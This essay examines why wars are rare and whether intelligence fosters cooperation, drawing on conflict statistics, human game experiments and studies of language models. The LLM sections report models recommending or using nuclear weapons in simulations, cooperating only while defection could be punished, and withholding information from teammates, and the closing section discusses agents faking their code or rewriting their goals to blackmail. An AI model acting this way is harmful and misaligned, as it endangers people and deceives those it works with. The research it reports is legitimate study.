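In *Why We Fight*, Blattman argues that rivals usually prefer to hate each other in peace because war is so ruinous. His best numbers concern ethnic violence. Political scientists counted the pairs of ethnic groups in Africa that lived close enough to compete, and found about one major case of violence a year for every 2,000 pairs. In India, there was less than one riot a year for every ten million people.

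A risk of 1 in 2,000 a year gives any one pair of neighbouring ethnic groups a 2.5 percent chance of serious violence in fifty years. But a country with 40 such pairs would have a 63 percent chance of at least one case in that time, if the risks were independent. Ethnic violence can therefore be rare between any two groups and still be part of most countries' recent history.

Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, offer two explanations for why ethnic groups are usually at peace, and neither requires people to like each other. In the first, everybody expects a quarrel between two individuals to spread quickly to both groups, so people are careful not to start one. In the second, the victim's group ignores the offence because it expects the offender's own group to find and punish him. The second seems safer, because a single mistake does not set off a riot.

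### Lawsuits and strikes

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Blattman describes wars, court battles and strikes as versions of the same problem. Lawsuits and strikes are useful comparisons because courts enforce legal settlements and wage contracts. That removes most of the commitment problem, so one might expect the sides in these disputes to fight less often than sides that could go to war.

Few lawsuits reach trial. The legal scholar Marc Galanter found in *The Vanishing Trial* (2004) that 11.5 percent of civil cases in US federal courts ended in a trial in 1962, and 1.8 percent in 2002. Judges dismiss or decide many of the other cases without a trial, so the share that settle is smaller than 98 percent. Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers put the settlement rate in two federal districts at about two thirds.

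Most grievances never become lawsuits. In a 1980 survey of American households, Richard Miller and Austin Sarat asked about grievances worth at least 1,000 dollars and what people did about them. The table combines their results with Galanter's trial rate for 2002. The two come from different courts and years, so the last column is only an illustration.

| What counts as a dispute | Number per 1,000 grievances | Share that would reach trial |
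|---|---|---|
| Someone has a grievance | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| They complain to the other side | 718 | 0.13% |
| The other side resists | 449 | 0.2% |
| They consult a lawyer | 103 | 0.9% |
| They file a lawsuit | 50 | 1.8% |

The number of trials is the same in every row, but the apparent risk of a trial differs by a factor of twenty. Threatening military force is closer to filing a lawsuit than to having a grievance, so the 4 percent figure for states is higher than the share of all their disagreements that lead to war.

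By these measures, strikes are more common than trials or wars. Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy studied large American wage negotiations from 1970 to 1989 and found that about one in ten led to a strike. Holdouts, in which employees keep working under the expired contract while talks continue, were several times as common. Enforceable contracts evidently do not prevent all damaging fights. The two sides still have private information and bargain hard, and a strike does so much less damage than a war that they have less reason to avoid it.

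Large strikes later became rare in the United States. The government counted 381 in 1970 and 5 in 2009. Unions and employers may have become better at negotiating, but union membership had also fallen sharply, and workers tend not to strike when they expect to lose.

### The disputes that nobody counts

*Why We Fight* uses a story from the Second World War to show the danger of counting only failures. The American military wanted to add armour where its returning bombers had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald advised protecting the engines and cockpit instead, because planes hit there had not come back. Historians of war have the opposite problem, since they mostly study the disputes that ended in fighting. They trace war to poverty, grievances and bad leaders, but many rivals with the same problems never fought.

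The choice of cases can greatly affect the share that end in war. *Destined for War* (2017), by the political scientist Graham Allison, lists 16 rivalries since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them (75 percent) ended in war. That figure is hard to compare with the 4 percent for militarised disputes because Allison chose major rivalries, some lasting decades, and people are more likely to remember a rivalry as major if it ended in war.

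Blattman's claims also go beyond the counts. He writes that a thousand wars have been averted for every one that happened, but nobody has a list of averted wars. He cites the French and British withdrawal from their African colonies as an example of peaceful compromise, but leaves out the wars in Algeria and Kenya. He defines war as prolonged violence between groups, so a deadly clash that ends within days supports his view that rivals usually avoid war.

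Disputes that are settled easily are the most likely to be missing from the data. If one government gives way before anyone makes a threat, the dispute is not recorded. Including these cases would make war look even rarer, but it would not make the disputes already recorded any less dangerous.

A dispute settled by threats still counts as one that avoided war. In 1994 the United States prepared to invade Haiti, where a general had overthrown the elected president. In Blattman's account, Colin Powell showed the general a video of American military planes taking off and told him it was two hours old, and the general gave in. Blattman also counts the many weaker states that submitted to empires and paid tribute as having avoided war. These cases support the bargaining theory, which predicts that the weaker side will usually concede, but they do not show that the sides reached an arrangement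 most people would call good.

### Has violence declined?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that nearly every kind of violence has declined over the long run. He put the worldwide death rate from war at almost 300 per 100,000 people a year during the Second World War, almost 30 during the Korean War and less than 1 in the early 2000s. The great powers fought one another in most years of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries but have not done so openly since 1953.

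Pinker credited several causes, including stronger governments and trade. The most relevant here is his "escalator of reason", the idea that people who learn to think abstractly can see a quarrel from the other side and may come to treat violence as a problem to solve instead of a contest to win. He pointed out that average intelligence test scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, and that far more people went to school.

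His most direct evidence about education comes from Clayton Thyne's study of civil wars in 160 countries between 1980 and 1999. A country one standard deviation above the average in primary-school enrolment was 73 percent less likely to have a civil war in the following year than a country one standard deviation below it. Thyne controlled for income, democracy and several other differences. But schools may prevent rebellion in ways that have little to do with reasoning. A government that builds them gives its citizens something they value, and young people with better prospects have more to lose by joining the rebels.

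The evidence about leaders is much weaker. Pinker compared estimates of American presidents' intelligence with the number of people who died in their wars, and found fewer deaths under the more intelligent presidents. But only about a dozen presidents had served since 1945, and Pinker said the result mostly reflected three, Kennedy, Carter and Clinton. Kennedy, though, expanded the American military role in Vietnam and took part in the Cuban missile crisis.

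Education may lower the risk of war on average, but it did not prevent the two largest wars of the twentieth century. Germany had some of the best schools and universities in the world both in 1914 and when Hitler came to power.

### Could the long peace be luck?

It is hard to test whether the decline in war is real because a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, a pattern statisticians call heavy-tailed. Adult height is not heavy-tailed, so a sample of a hundred people gives a good estimate of the average, and adding one more person won't change it much. But a single new war could kill more people than all the wars of the past fifty years.

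Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). He found that the sizes of the larger wars roughly follow a power law, in which the share of wars that kill more than x soldiers is proportional to x^−0.53, with the exponent an estimate. When x becomes ten times larger, the share falls to about 30 percent of its previous value. So about 30 percent of the wars that kill more than 100,000 soldiers should kill more than a million.

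Clauset then found that the pattern since 1945 would not be surprising if nothing had changed. The world had gone through calm periods before, and he estimated that this one would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically convincing evidence of a change.

A simple calculation gives a similar impression. There were two world wars in the 130 years from 1816 to 1945, or one every 65 years on average. If such wars began at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 80 years after 1945 would be about 29 percent. But two events are far too few to estimate a rate reliably.

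Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) studied the wars of the past two thousand years in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*. They argued that the average size of past wars considerably understates the danger, because such a record usually omits the worst wars that could have happened. They also found no clear trend in the time between very large wars.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller objected to dividing war deaths by the world's population. A war that kills 100,000 people causes 5 deaths per 100,000 in a world of two billion but 1.25 in a world of eight billion, although it is just as bad for the countries that fight it. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he instead measured how often states used force against other states that they could plausibly fight. He found no general decline over two centuries, although the rate dropped after the Cold War. He also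 did not find that wars had become less likely to grow very large once they began.

Pinker's measure, war deaths divided by population, is reasonable for estimating an average person's risk of dying in a war. But it shouldn't be used to judge whether governments have become more peaceful, because population growth alone could make the rate fall.

### Pinker's replies

In *Fooled by Belligerence* (2012), Pinker answered an earlier version of Taleb's criticism. He pointed out that his book had discussed power laws at length and had considered whether the long peace was luck. He wrote that he had described the past and had not predicted that a major war could not happen again.

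He also cited evidence other than the number of large wars. Homicide in Western Europe fell steeply from the Middle Ages onwards, and governments abolished slavery and judicial torture. Many countries have ended conscription, and conquest has become less acceptable. These changes don't depend on a few rare events, so the short record since 1945 doesn't count against them. They make it more plausible that attitudes to war have changed too, but a society can stop torturing criminals and still build weapons capable of killing millions.

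Clauset's failure to find a trend also doesn't show that there is none. If his test needs another century of peace to detect an improvement, it would have missed a real one that began in 1945. In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård (2020) used a method that considers wars of all sizes, not just the largest. Their most likely date for a change was 1950, after which wars between states tended to kill fewer people. They presented this as evidence of a change, not proof.

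An average person's risk of dying in war was clearly much lower in the early 2000s than in the first half of the twentieth century. It is much less clear whether the risk of another enormous war has fallen, and that risk makes up a large part of the total danger.

### The latest figures

The recent record is worse than the one Pinker had when he wrote. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts a conflict involving a state once it causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year. It recorded 65 such conflicts in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). The counts for 2023 and 2024 were already very high, at 59 and 61 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2025).

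Thirteen of the 65 conflicts were wars, meaning they caused at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year. That was the most wars since 1992. Among conflicts that had already become deadly, the base rate for war was therefore 20 percent.

Eight of the conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023. They included the wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and Israel, as well as the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan. Eight is also a record, but there are now many more states. The United Nations' 51 members in 1945 could form 1,275 pairs, and its 193 members today can form 18,528. Most of these pairs are too far apart to fight, so opportunities for war have grown less than the number of pairs. Still, Vasquez observed that in the decades after 1945, the number of states grew greatly while the number of wars between them stayed about the same.

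Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, including civilians. PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, gives 188,000 for 2024. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, puts the 2025 total at more than 255,000, although she also uses Uppsala's data. The Uppsala total has three parts:

- Battle deaths in conflicts involving states were about 153,000. Russia's war in Ukraine alone accounted for 94,700, or 62 percent.
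- Deliberate attacks on civilians killed about 76,500, more than five times as many as in 2024. The main reason was the massacres in El Fasher, a city in Sudan.
- Fighting between groups that are not states, such as drug cartels, killed about 14,500, the fewest since 2013.

Battle deaths in 2025 came to about 1.9 per 100,000 people worldwide, at least twice Pinker's figure for the early 2000s but far below the figure for the Korean War. Without the war in Ukraine, the rate would have been about 0.7, low enough to look like a return to the calm of the early 2000s.

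### What the trend can show about intelligence

Even if the long decline is real, it is hard to tell how much of it came from better reasoning. Schooling and test scores rose during the same period as incomes, trade and life expectancy. Democracy spread, international organisations multiplied, and nuclear weapons made a war between great powers far more destructive. Each of these other changes could have reduced war without anybody becoming more intelligent, just as American strikes became rarer when unions lost members.

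Some of these causes may be products of intelligence, since people had to invent peacekeeping, weapons inspections and international courts, and work out how to make them useful. If so, a study that holds institutions constant will miss part of what reasoning achieved. But the same growth in knowledge that helped governments avoid some wars also produced machine guns and nuclear weapons, which increased the number of people a war could kill.

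The rise in conflict since the early 2010s is evidence against a simple version of Pinker's theory. People did not become less educated during those years, and world literacy kept rising, so other influences can outweigh education for a decade or more. This doesn't rule out a slow benefit from education over centuries, but we have only one world history from which to estimate it. Laboratory experiments have an advantage because they can give the same game to players who differ in intelligence.

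## Do more intelligent players cooperate more?

In 2008 the economist Garett Jones compared prisoner's dilemma experiments run at different American universities. Students cooperated about 5 to 8 percent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an entrance test. But universities with high scores also differ in wealth, teaching and much else, so the comparison cannot show that reasoning ability made the difference.

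Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, grouped players by their individual scores on a Raven test, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. Students at the University of Warwick took the test, and two days later those with higher scores played in one set of sessions and those with lower scores in another. The researchers did not tell the students how the groups were chosen.

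Each player played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for real money with a series of anonymous partners. After each round, the game had a 75 percent chance of continuing, so each game lasted four rounds on average. Experimenters call holding back "cooperating" and attacking "defecting". The payoffs, in points with the player's own first, were as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
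| Player cooperates | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| Player defects | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

Both groups cooperated at about the same rate in the first five games. The high-scoring group's rate then rose to 80–90 percent, while the low-scoring group's stayed at about 40 percent. The high scorers also earned more, because two players who cooperate get nearly twice as much as two who defect.

The groups did not seem to differ in goodwill. When asked afterwards whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, both groups gave similar answers. But players in the low-scoring group more often defected right after both players had cooperated. This earned them 2 extra points immediately and usually ended their partner's cooperation. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", the psychologists' term for knowing a rule but failing to apply it. If anything, the high scorers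 punished partners who defected more reliably.

The researchers also sorted some players by personality. Agreeable people cooperated more at first, but the effect did not last.

### When does a higher score help?

Proto and colleagues repeated the experiment with only a 50 percent chance of another round. Both groups rarely cooperated, except in one unusual high-scoring session.

Cooperation was still an equilibrium in the shorter game, but it was riskier. Suppose a player thinks the partner will either cooperate until somebody defects or defect every time. With a 75 percent chance of another round, cooperating with the first kind of partner earns 192 points on average and defecting earns 125. Opening with cooperation against the second kind earns 13 points less than defecting. Cooperation is therefore worth trying if there is at least a 16 percent chance that the partner is the first kind.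 With a 50 percent chance of another round, cooperating with the first kind earns 96 points on average and defecting earns 75, so that chance must be at least 38 percent.

So the more intelligent players were better at keeping cooperation going when the game made it clearly worthwhile, rather than simply liking to cooperate. Three other repeated games, each with a 75 percent chance of another round, help explain why.

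| Game | Gain from breaking a cooperative pattern for one round | Did the high-scoring group do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 points | Yes |
| A version of chicken | 4 points | Yes |
| Stag hunt | None | No |
| Taking turns at the better prize | None | No, though it learned slightly faster |

In the version of chicken, two players who compromised got 48 each, a player who insisted against one who gave way got 52, and two who insisted got 10 each. As the session went on, the high-scoring group learned to compromise more often, while the low-scoring group compromised less often. In the stag hunt, a player who left the partner to hunt alone got 25 instead of 48. Players had nothing to gain by leaving, so both groups soon cooperated.

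The stag hunt is the game that most resembles a war started by fear. Higher intelligence scores made no difference in it, but both groups did well. However, a player whose partner abandoned the hunt lost only one round's points and could try again, whereas a government that holds back and suffers a surprise attack may not get another chance.

There is also some evidence from games played only once. In one studied by the economist Stephen Burks and his colleagues, the first player sent money and the second decided how much to send back. People with higher scores sent more when they went first. When they went second, they returned more than others did to a generous partner and less to an ungenerous one.

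### What happens when the groups mix?

Real societies do not sort people by test score before they meet, so *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2021) compared groups separated by score with mixed ones. In the experiment, 214 people in Heidelberg played the same prisoner's dilemma as before.

In roughly the first half of each session, the high-scoring groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more often than the mixed groups, and the low-scoring groups about 22 points less often. Mixing raised average earnings. The low scorers earned more because they learned more quickly to cooperate, while the high scorers earned less than they would have among themselves.

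The high scorers also played more harshly in mixed groups. After a partner defected, they were less likely to return to cooperation than when everybody in the room had a high score. Proto and colleagues attribute this to mistakes. A player may lose track of a plan, for example by forgetting that the partner has just made amends, or may press the wrong button. People with lower scores make more of these errors, and in the researchers' model, a population that makes more errors drifts towards harsher strategies.

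Frequent errors make the long-term reward for cooperating much less certain, so a quick gain looks better by comparison. If each player makes a mistake in one round in twenty, two players have a 66 percent chance of getting through four rounds without a mistake. If each makes a mistake in three rounds in twenty, the chance falls to 27 percent.

People react differently when they know a mistake was not their partner's fault. In an experiment by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, the experimenters sometimes changed a player's choice at random, and players became more forgiving. Proto and colleagues suggest this may be because punishing a partner for bad luck cannot make the partner more careful.

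### Does it help to know who is more intelligent?

The players in these experiments did not know their partners' scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told some pairs roughly how their scores compared, but not others. In the prisoner's dilemma, this information reduced cooperation. Higher-scoring players trusted their partners less when they knew the partners had lower scores, and those partners more often received 12 points for cooperating while the other player defected.

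The researchers also used the turn-taking game, in which two players had to agree on one of two outcomes. One was worth 48 to the first player and 25 to the second, and the other was worth the reverse. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. The fair solution is to alternate between the two outcomes. But when players knew the intelligence scores, the higher-scoring ones tried to force the outcome they preferred, and the pairs coordinated less well.

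When the smaller prize was 12 instead of 25, revealing the scores no longer did significant damage, and the higher-scoring players gave way more. Lambrecht and colleagues think the lower-scoring players became less willing to accept the smaller prize, which discouraged the higher-scoring ones from pushing for the larger one. Pushing, like making an irrevocable demand, is worthwhile only if the other side is likely to yield.

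So when one player knew they were more able than the other, the advantage seen among equally able players became partly a way to get a larger share. This matters for international disputes, where governments judge each other's competence.

The experiments are good evidence that people who reason better can cooperate better, since the researchers chose the groups and the money was real. But the players were nearly all students and earned only about 20 pounds or euros. They knew the exact payoffs, and nobody could eliminate a partner or become permanently stronger. So the results are mostly relevant to the temptation to take a quick gain, and much less to hidden strength or shifting power.

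### Do reasoning models contribute less?

Researchers have also had large language models play similar games. These are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions or follow instructions. Some are "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. Reasoning models are usually better than other language models at mathematics and programming, so one might expect them to cooperate better too.

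Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found the opposite in a public-goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for several players. Seven copies of the same model each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally. With all seven in one group, a player who contributed one token got back about 0.23 tokens, but the group gained 0.6.

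In each round, the players could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. A punishment cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Including the 20 tokens available for rewards and punishments, each player would end a round with 52 tokens if everybody contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average payoff per round |
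|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | not given |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, each contributed less than the four ordinary models. But o3-mini contributed more when the researchers set it to reason for longer, so reasoning does not always reduce contributions.

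The payoffs of o3-mini moved in the opposite direction, however. Without punishments, a group whose members each contributed 12.6 tokens would have earned about 47.5. The high-effort version earned only 37, less than if nobody had contributed. The players lost more by punishing one another than they gained by cooperating, much as two countries can lose more in a war than the disputed territory is worth.

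The instructions did not tell the models what to aim for. A model that kept its tokens may have reasoned correctly about how to maximise its own score, while another may have assumed it should help the group, so the low contributions do not show that reasoning models misunderstood the game.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also links reasoning to less cooperation and less willingness to punish players who break the group's norms. Groups earned less when some or all of their members were the reasoning model o1. The title comes from a 2012 study by the psychologist David Rand and colleagues, in which people who decided quickly gave more to a common fund. A large replication in 2017 did not find this effect overall, so the comparison with people is weak.

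### Newer models and different developers

OpenAI has since replaced o1 and o3-mini, and among later models, better reasoning does not always mean less cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in early 2026. These companies have released more capable models since.

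The models had fairly similar scores in games that test coordination or the ability to think several steps ahead. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-off prisoner's dilemmas. Who developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation.

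The trends over time also differed between companies. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Google's rate rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Within a single generation, larger models often cooperated more than smaller ones. GPT-5.4, for example, cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. If intelligence alone determined cooperation, the companies' models should have changed in the same direction as they improved.

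The last round of a ten-round game is especially revealing because players can no longer punish a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in that round 57 percent of the time, while people usually do so 10 to 20 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth. A partner who saw only the first nine rounds might trust both models, but Gemini 3 Pro seems to have cooperated only while it had something to gain. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for itself, but grants that Claude may not have worked backwards from the end of the game.

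A longer memory can also change how often a model cooperates. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when it saw one past round, and 25 percent when it saw eighty. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B cooperated almost every time, however much history they saw. The Warwick students, by contrast, cooperated with partners who did the same and punished those who did not.

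### Simulated nuclear crises

A game with two buttons leaves out most of what leaders do in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

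At least one side made nuclear threats or similar signals in every game, and both sides did in 95 percent of games. The models often went beyond threats and signals.

| Model | Used tactical (smaller, battlefield) nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so in one game. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, to imitate accidents. In both cases, though, GPT-5.2 had already chosen a very aggressive action.

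Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. When both sides had a record of doing what they said, the conflict escalated faster. This resembles the spiral model more than a successful bluff in the game of chicken.

Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was reducing its violence. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of all choices.

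GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. It was cautious without one and lost all four of those games against other models, but with a deadline it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. In one twelve-turn game, Claude was far ahead in the eleventh turn. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

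The models predicted each other quite well much of the time, and they described their opponents' habits accurately. That did not lead them to a settlement. But Payne's design gave them little reason to look for one, because every game ended with a winner and a loser, and a model that conceded territory would probably have lost.

### How much depends on the question?

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with short questions instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about how far a state should escalate a crisis. Eight models answered each version of each scenario five times: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.

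In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM). Nearly all of these answers were threats, and each model's rate of nuclear use was below 2 percent. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43 percent of the time. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real military doctrine, and there were no human answers to compare it with.

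*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that even the language of the question can affect a model's advice. Nine models advised a fictional country called Alpha on whether to launch a nuclear strike against a rival that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch at the following rates.

| Alpha's position before the decision | Prompt in English | Prompt in Japanese |
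|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% | 90% |
| Even | 93% | 17% |
| Winning | 40% | 0% |

The language the model reasoned in mattered most. When Alpha was already winning, telling Claude to reason in Japanese about an English prompt reduced the launch rate from 93 to 37 percent. The 93 percent is higher than the 40 percent in the table because these prompts also told the model to write out its reasoning, and doing so in English made a launch much more likely.

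Claude's Japanese answers often mentioned the moral consequences or the people who would die, although the prompt mentioned neither. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also recommended a launch less often in Japanese, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro when Alpha was winning. The other five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) recommended a launch most of the time in every language.

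Switching to Japanese in the middle of a problem plausibly changes which considerations a model takes into account. It does not make the model less intelligent, or at least not in a way that would explain these results.

Small changes to the instructions can have a similar effect. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a 14-day simulation in which a small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries. Asking it to think privately about ways to de-escalate before each move reduced its average escalation score by 57 percent. Making its answers less random reduced the score by up to 48 percent. They tested only this model, which is much weaker than the others described here.

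GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results.

| Study | The model's task | How often it chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power through a long crisis | In 64% of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | In under 2% of its answers |
| Touchent | Help a country win when its rival cannot retaliate | In 93 to 100% of its answers |

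The rates are not directly comparable because the first row counts whole games, in which the model had many chances to escalate. Even so, they make it hard to generalize about GPT-5.2's attitude to nuclear war. No real cities were at risk in any of these tests, and the model may have treated a fictional war as a board game, which is how Touchent's prompt described it.

Touchent's instructions said that Alpha's leaders expected the model to win, and launching always achieved that. The game contained no deal that both sides would prefer, so a recommendation to launch shows a willingness to pursue the stated goal without restraint rather than a failure to find such a deal. In the human experiments, by contrast, both players could earn more by cooperating, and neither had to beat the other.

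Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option and let the models write their own recommendation. In questions about whether to join an arms-control agreement, the models chose this option in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. A test that offers only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" can therefore miss the kind of bargain that the theory of war is about.

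### Ability and willingness

In the Warwick experiment, the two groups started with similar attitudes and faced the same payoffs, so the later gap in cooperation probably came from ability. Whether that ability was useful still depended on incentives, because the gap mostly disappeared when the game was likely to end soon. Among language models, the pattern is closer to the reverse, because models with similar strategic skill differ widely in how much they cooperate.

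In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) separated ability from willingness more directly. Ten copies of a model each had tasks that required information the others held. They could share it without losing anything, and they were told to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Yet OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79 percent. Across the eight models tested, all from 2025, general capability did not predict success, though eight is too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

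The researchers then automated one half of the work at a time. When a program answered every request for information, o3 reached 95 percent of the maximum, so it could ask for what it needed and complete its tasks. When the program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15 percent. Its main problem was not sharing what it knew, or sharing it too late. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99 percent in the same test.

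The two kinds of failure needed different remedies. Models that were bad at the task roughly doubled their results when the instructions spelled out what to do. Models that withheld information improved when they received a small bonus for each truthful answer, about a tenth of the usual reward.

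## Could far more capable agents remove the causes of war?

The models in these experiments could exchange messages, but none could inspect another to check what it would do. Future AI systems may be able to, because they are computer programs, and one program can in principle copy, read and test another. Some optimists argue that very intelligent agents with this ability would have no need to fight.

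People find it hard to trust a government's promises because they cannot know what its leaders are thinking. An AI agent could show a rival its source code, the instructions it runs on, to prove that it was not planning an attack or that it would keep to a treaty.

Two such agents could also settle a dispute by simulating a war and honouring the result. In the island example, a simulated war with the same odds as the real one would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, instead of the 45 and 25 they expected from fighting. The simulation could account for secret weapons if each agent gave its secrets to a program that revealed only the winner. Powell objected that the loser of such a lottery could still fight, but here each agent would first have proved that it would accept defeat.

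### Merging two sets of goals

The most ambitious proposal is for the agents to build a single successor that pursues both of their goals, so that they are no longer rivals. Suppose A wants to build observatories and B wants to plant forests on the same 100 plots of land. Each of the 50 mountain plots is worth 3 to A as an observatory site or 1 to B as forest. Each of the 50 lowland plots is worth 1 to A or 3 to B, so all the land together is worth 200 to either agent. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the land's value.

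| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| War | 80 | 80 |
| Each takes half of the mountains and half of the lowlands | 100 | 100 |
| A successor gives both goals equal weight | 150 | 150 |

To merge, A and B jointly design a new agent, C, which tries to maximise the value of the observatories plus the value of the forests. They then give C everything they own. C builds observatories in the mountains and plants forests in the lowlands.

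Ordinary trade could lead to the same use of the land. But trading partners keep separate goals, so one may later gain by breaking the deal. C has no such motive, because cutting down a lowland forest to build an observatory would lower its own total.

The terms of the merger can reflect the agents' strength. If A would win a war with probability 0.95, war is worth 152 to A, which is more than the 150 it would get from an equal merger. Raising the weight that the merged agent, C, gives to observatories changes nothing until it reaches three times the weight on forests, and beyond that point C builds observatories everywhere and B gets nothing. A and B can instead draw lots, with a 90 percent chance of an equal merger and a 10 percent chance that C will care only about observatories. A then expects 155 and B expects 135, so both do better than they would in a war, which would be worth only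 8 to B.

The agents still have to choose the terms of a merger, and they have plenty to bargain over. When they are equally strong, a lottery of this kind can give A up to about 173 and still leave B with the 80 it expects from war.

B must also be sure that C has the goals A says it has. Sceptics object that A could show B harmless code and run something else. Building C together from the start would help, but today's AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and nobody can yet reliably read their goals from the billions of numbers inside them. A might also hold back some of its resources. European royal families tried something like a merger by marrying their children to each other, but they could not choose their grandchildren's goals.

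An agent could also change its own goals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, might do this to become better at cooperating and making promises. It might also do so to become better at threatening others and at engaging in or resisting blackmail. If so, intelligence would have some influence on what an agent wants as well as how it pursues it, though not necessarily toward peace.

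### Programs that read each other

The mathematical support for the optimists comes from games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes his solution to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players submit a program that holds back if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise attacks.

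With the payoffs used earlier, the program works as follows:

- If both submit this program, the codes match and each side gets 3.
- If A submits any other program, B's program attacks. A then gets 1 by attacking or 0 by holding back.

Neither side can gain by submitting something else, so holding back is an equilibrium even though the sides play only once and no court enforces anything. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. An unconditional promise to hold back would not be enough, because B would do best to attack anyone who made it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) also notes that a commitment can solve the prisoner's dilemma only if it depends on what the other player does.

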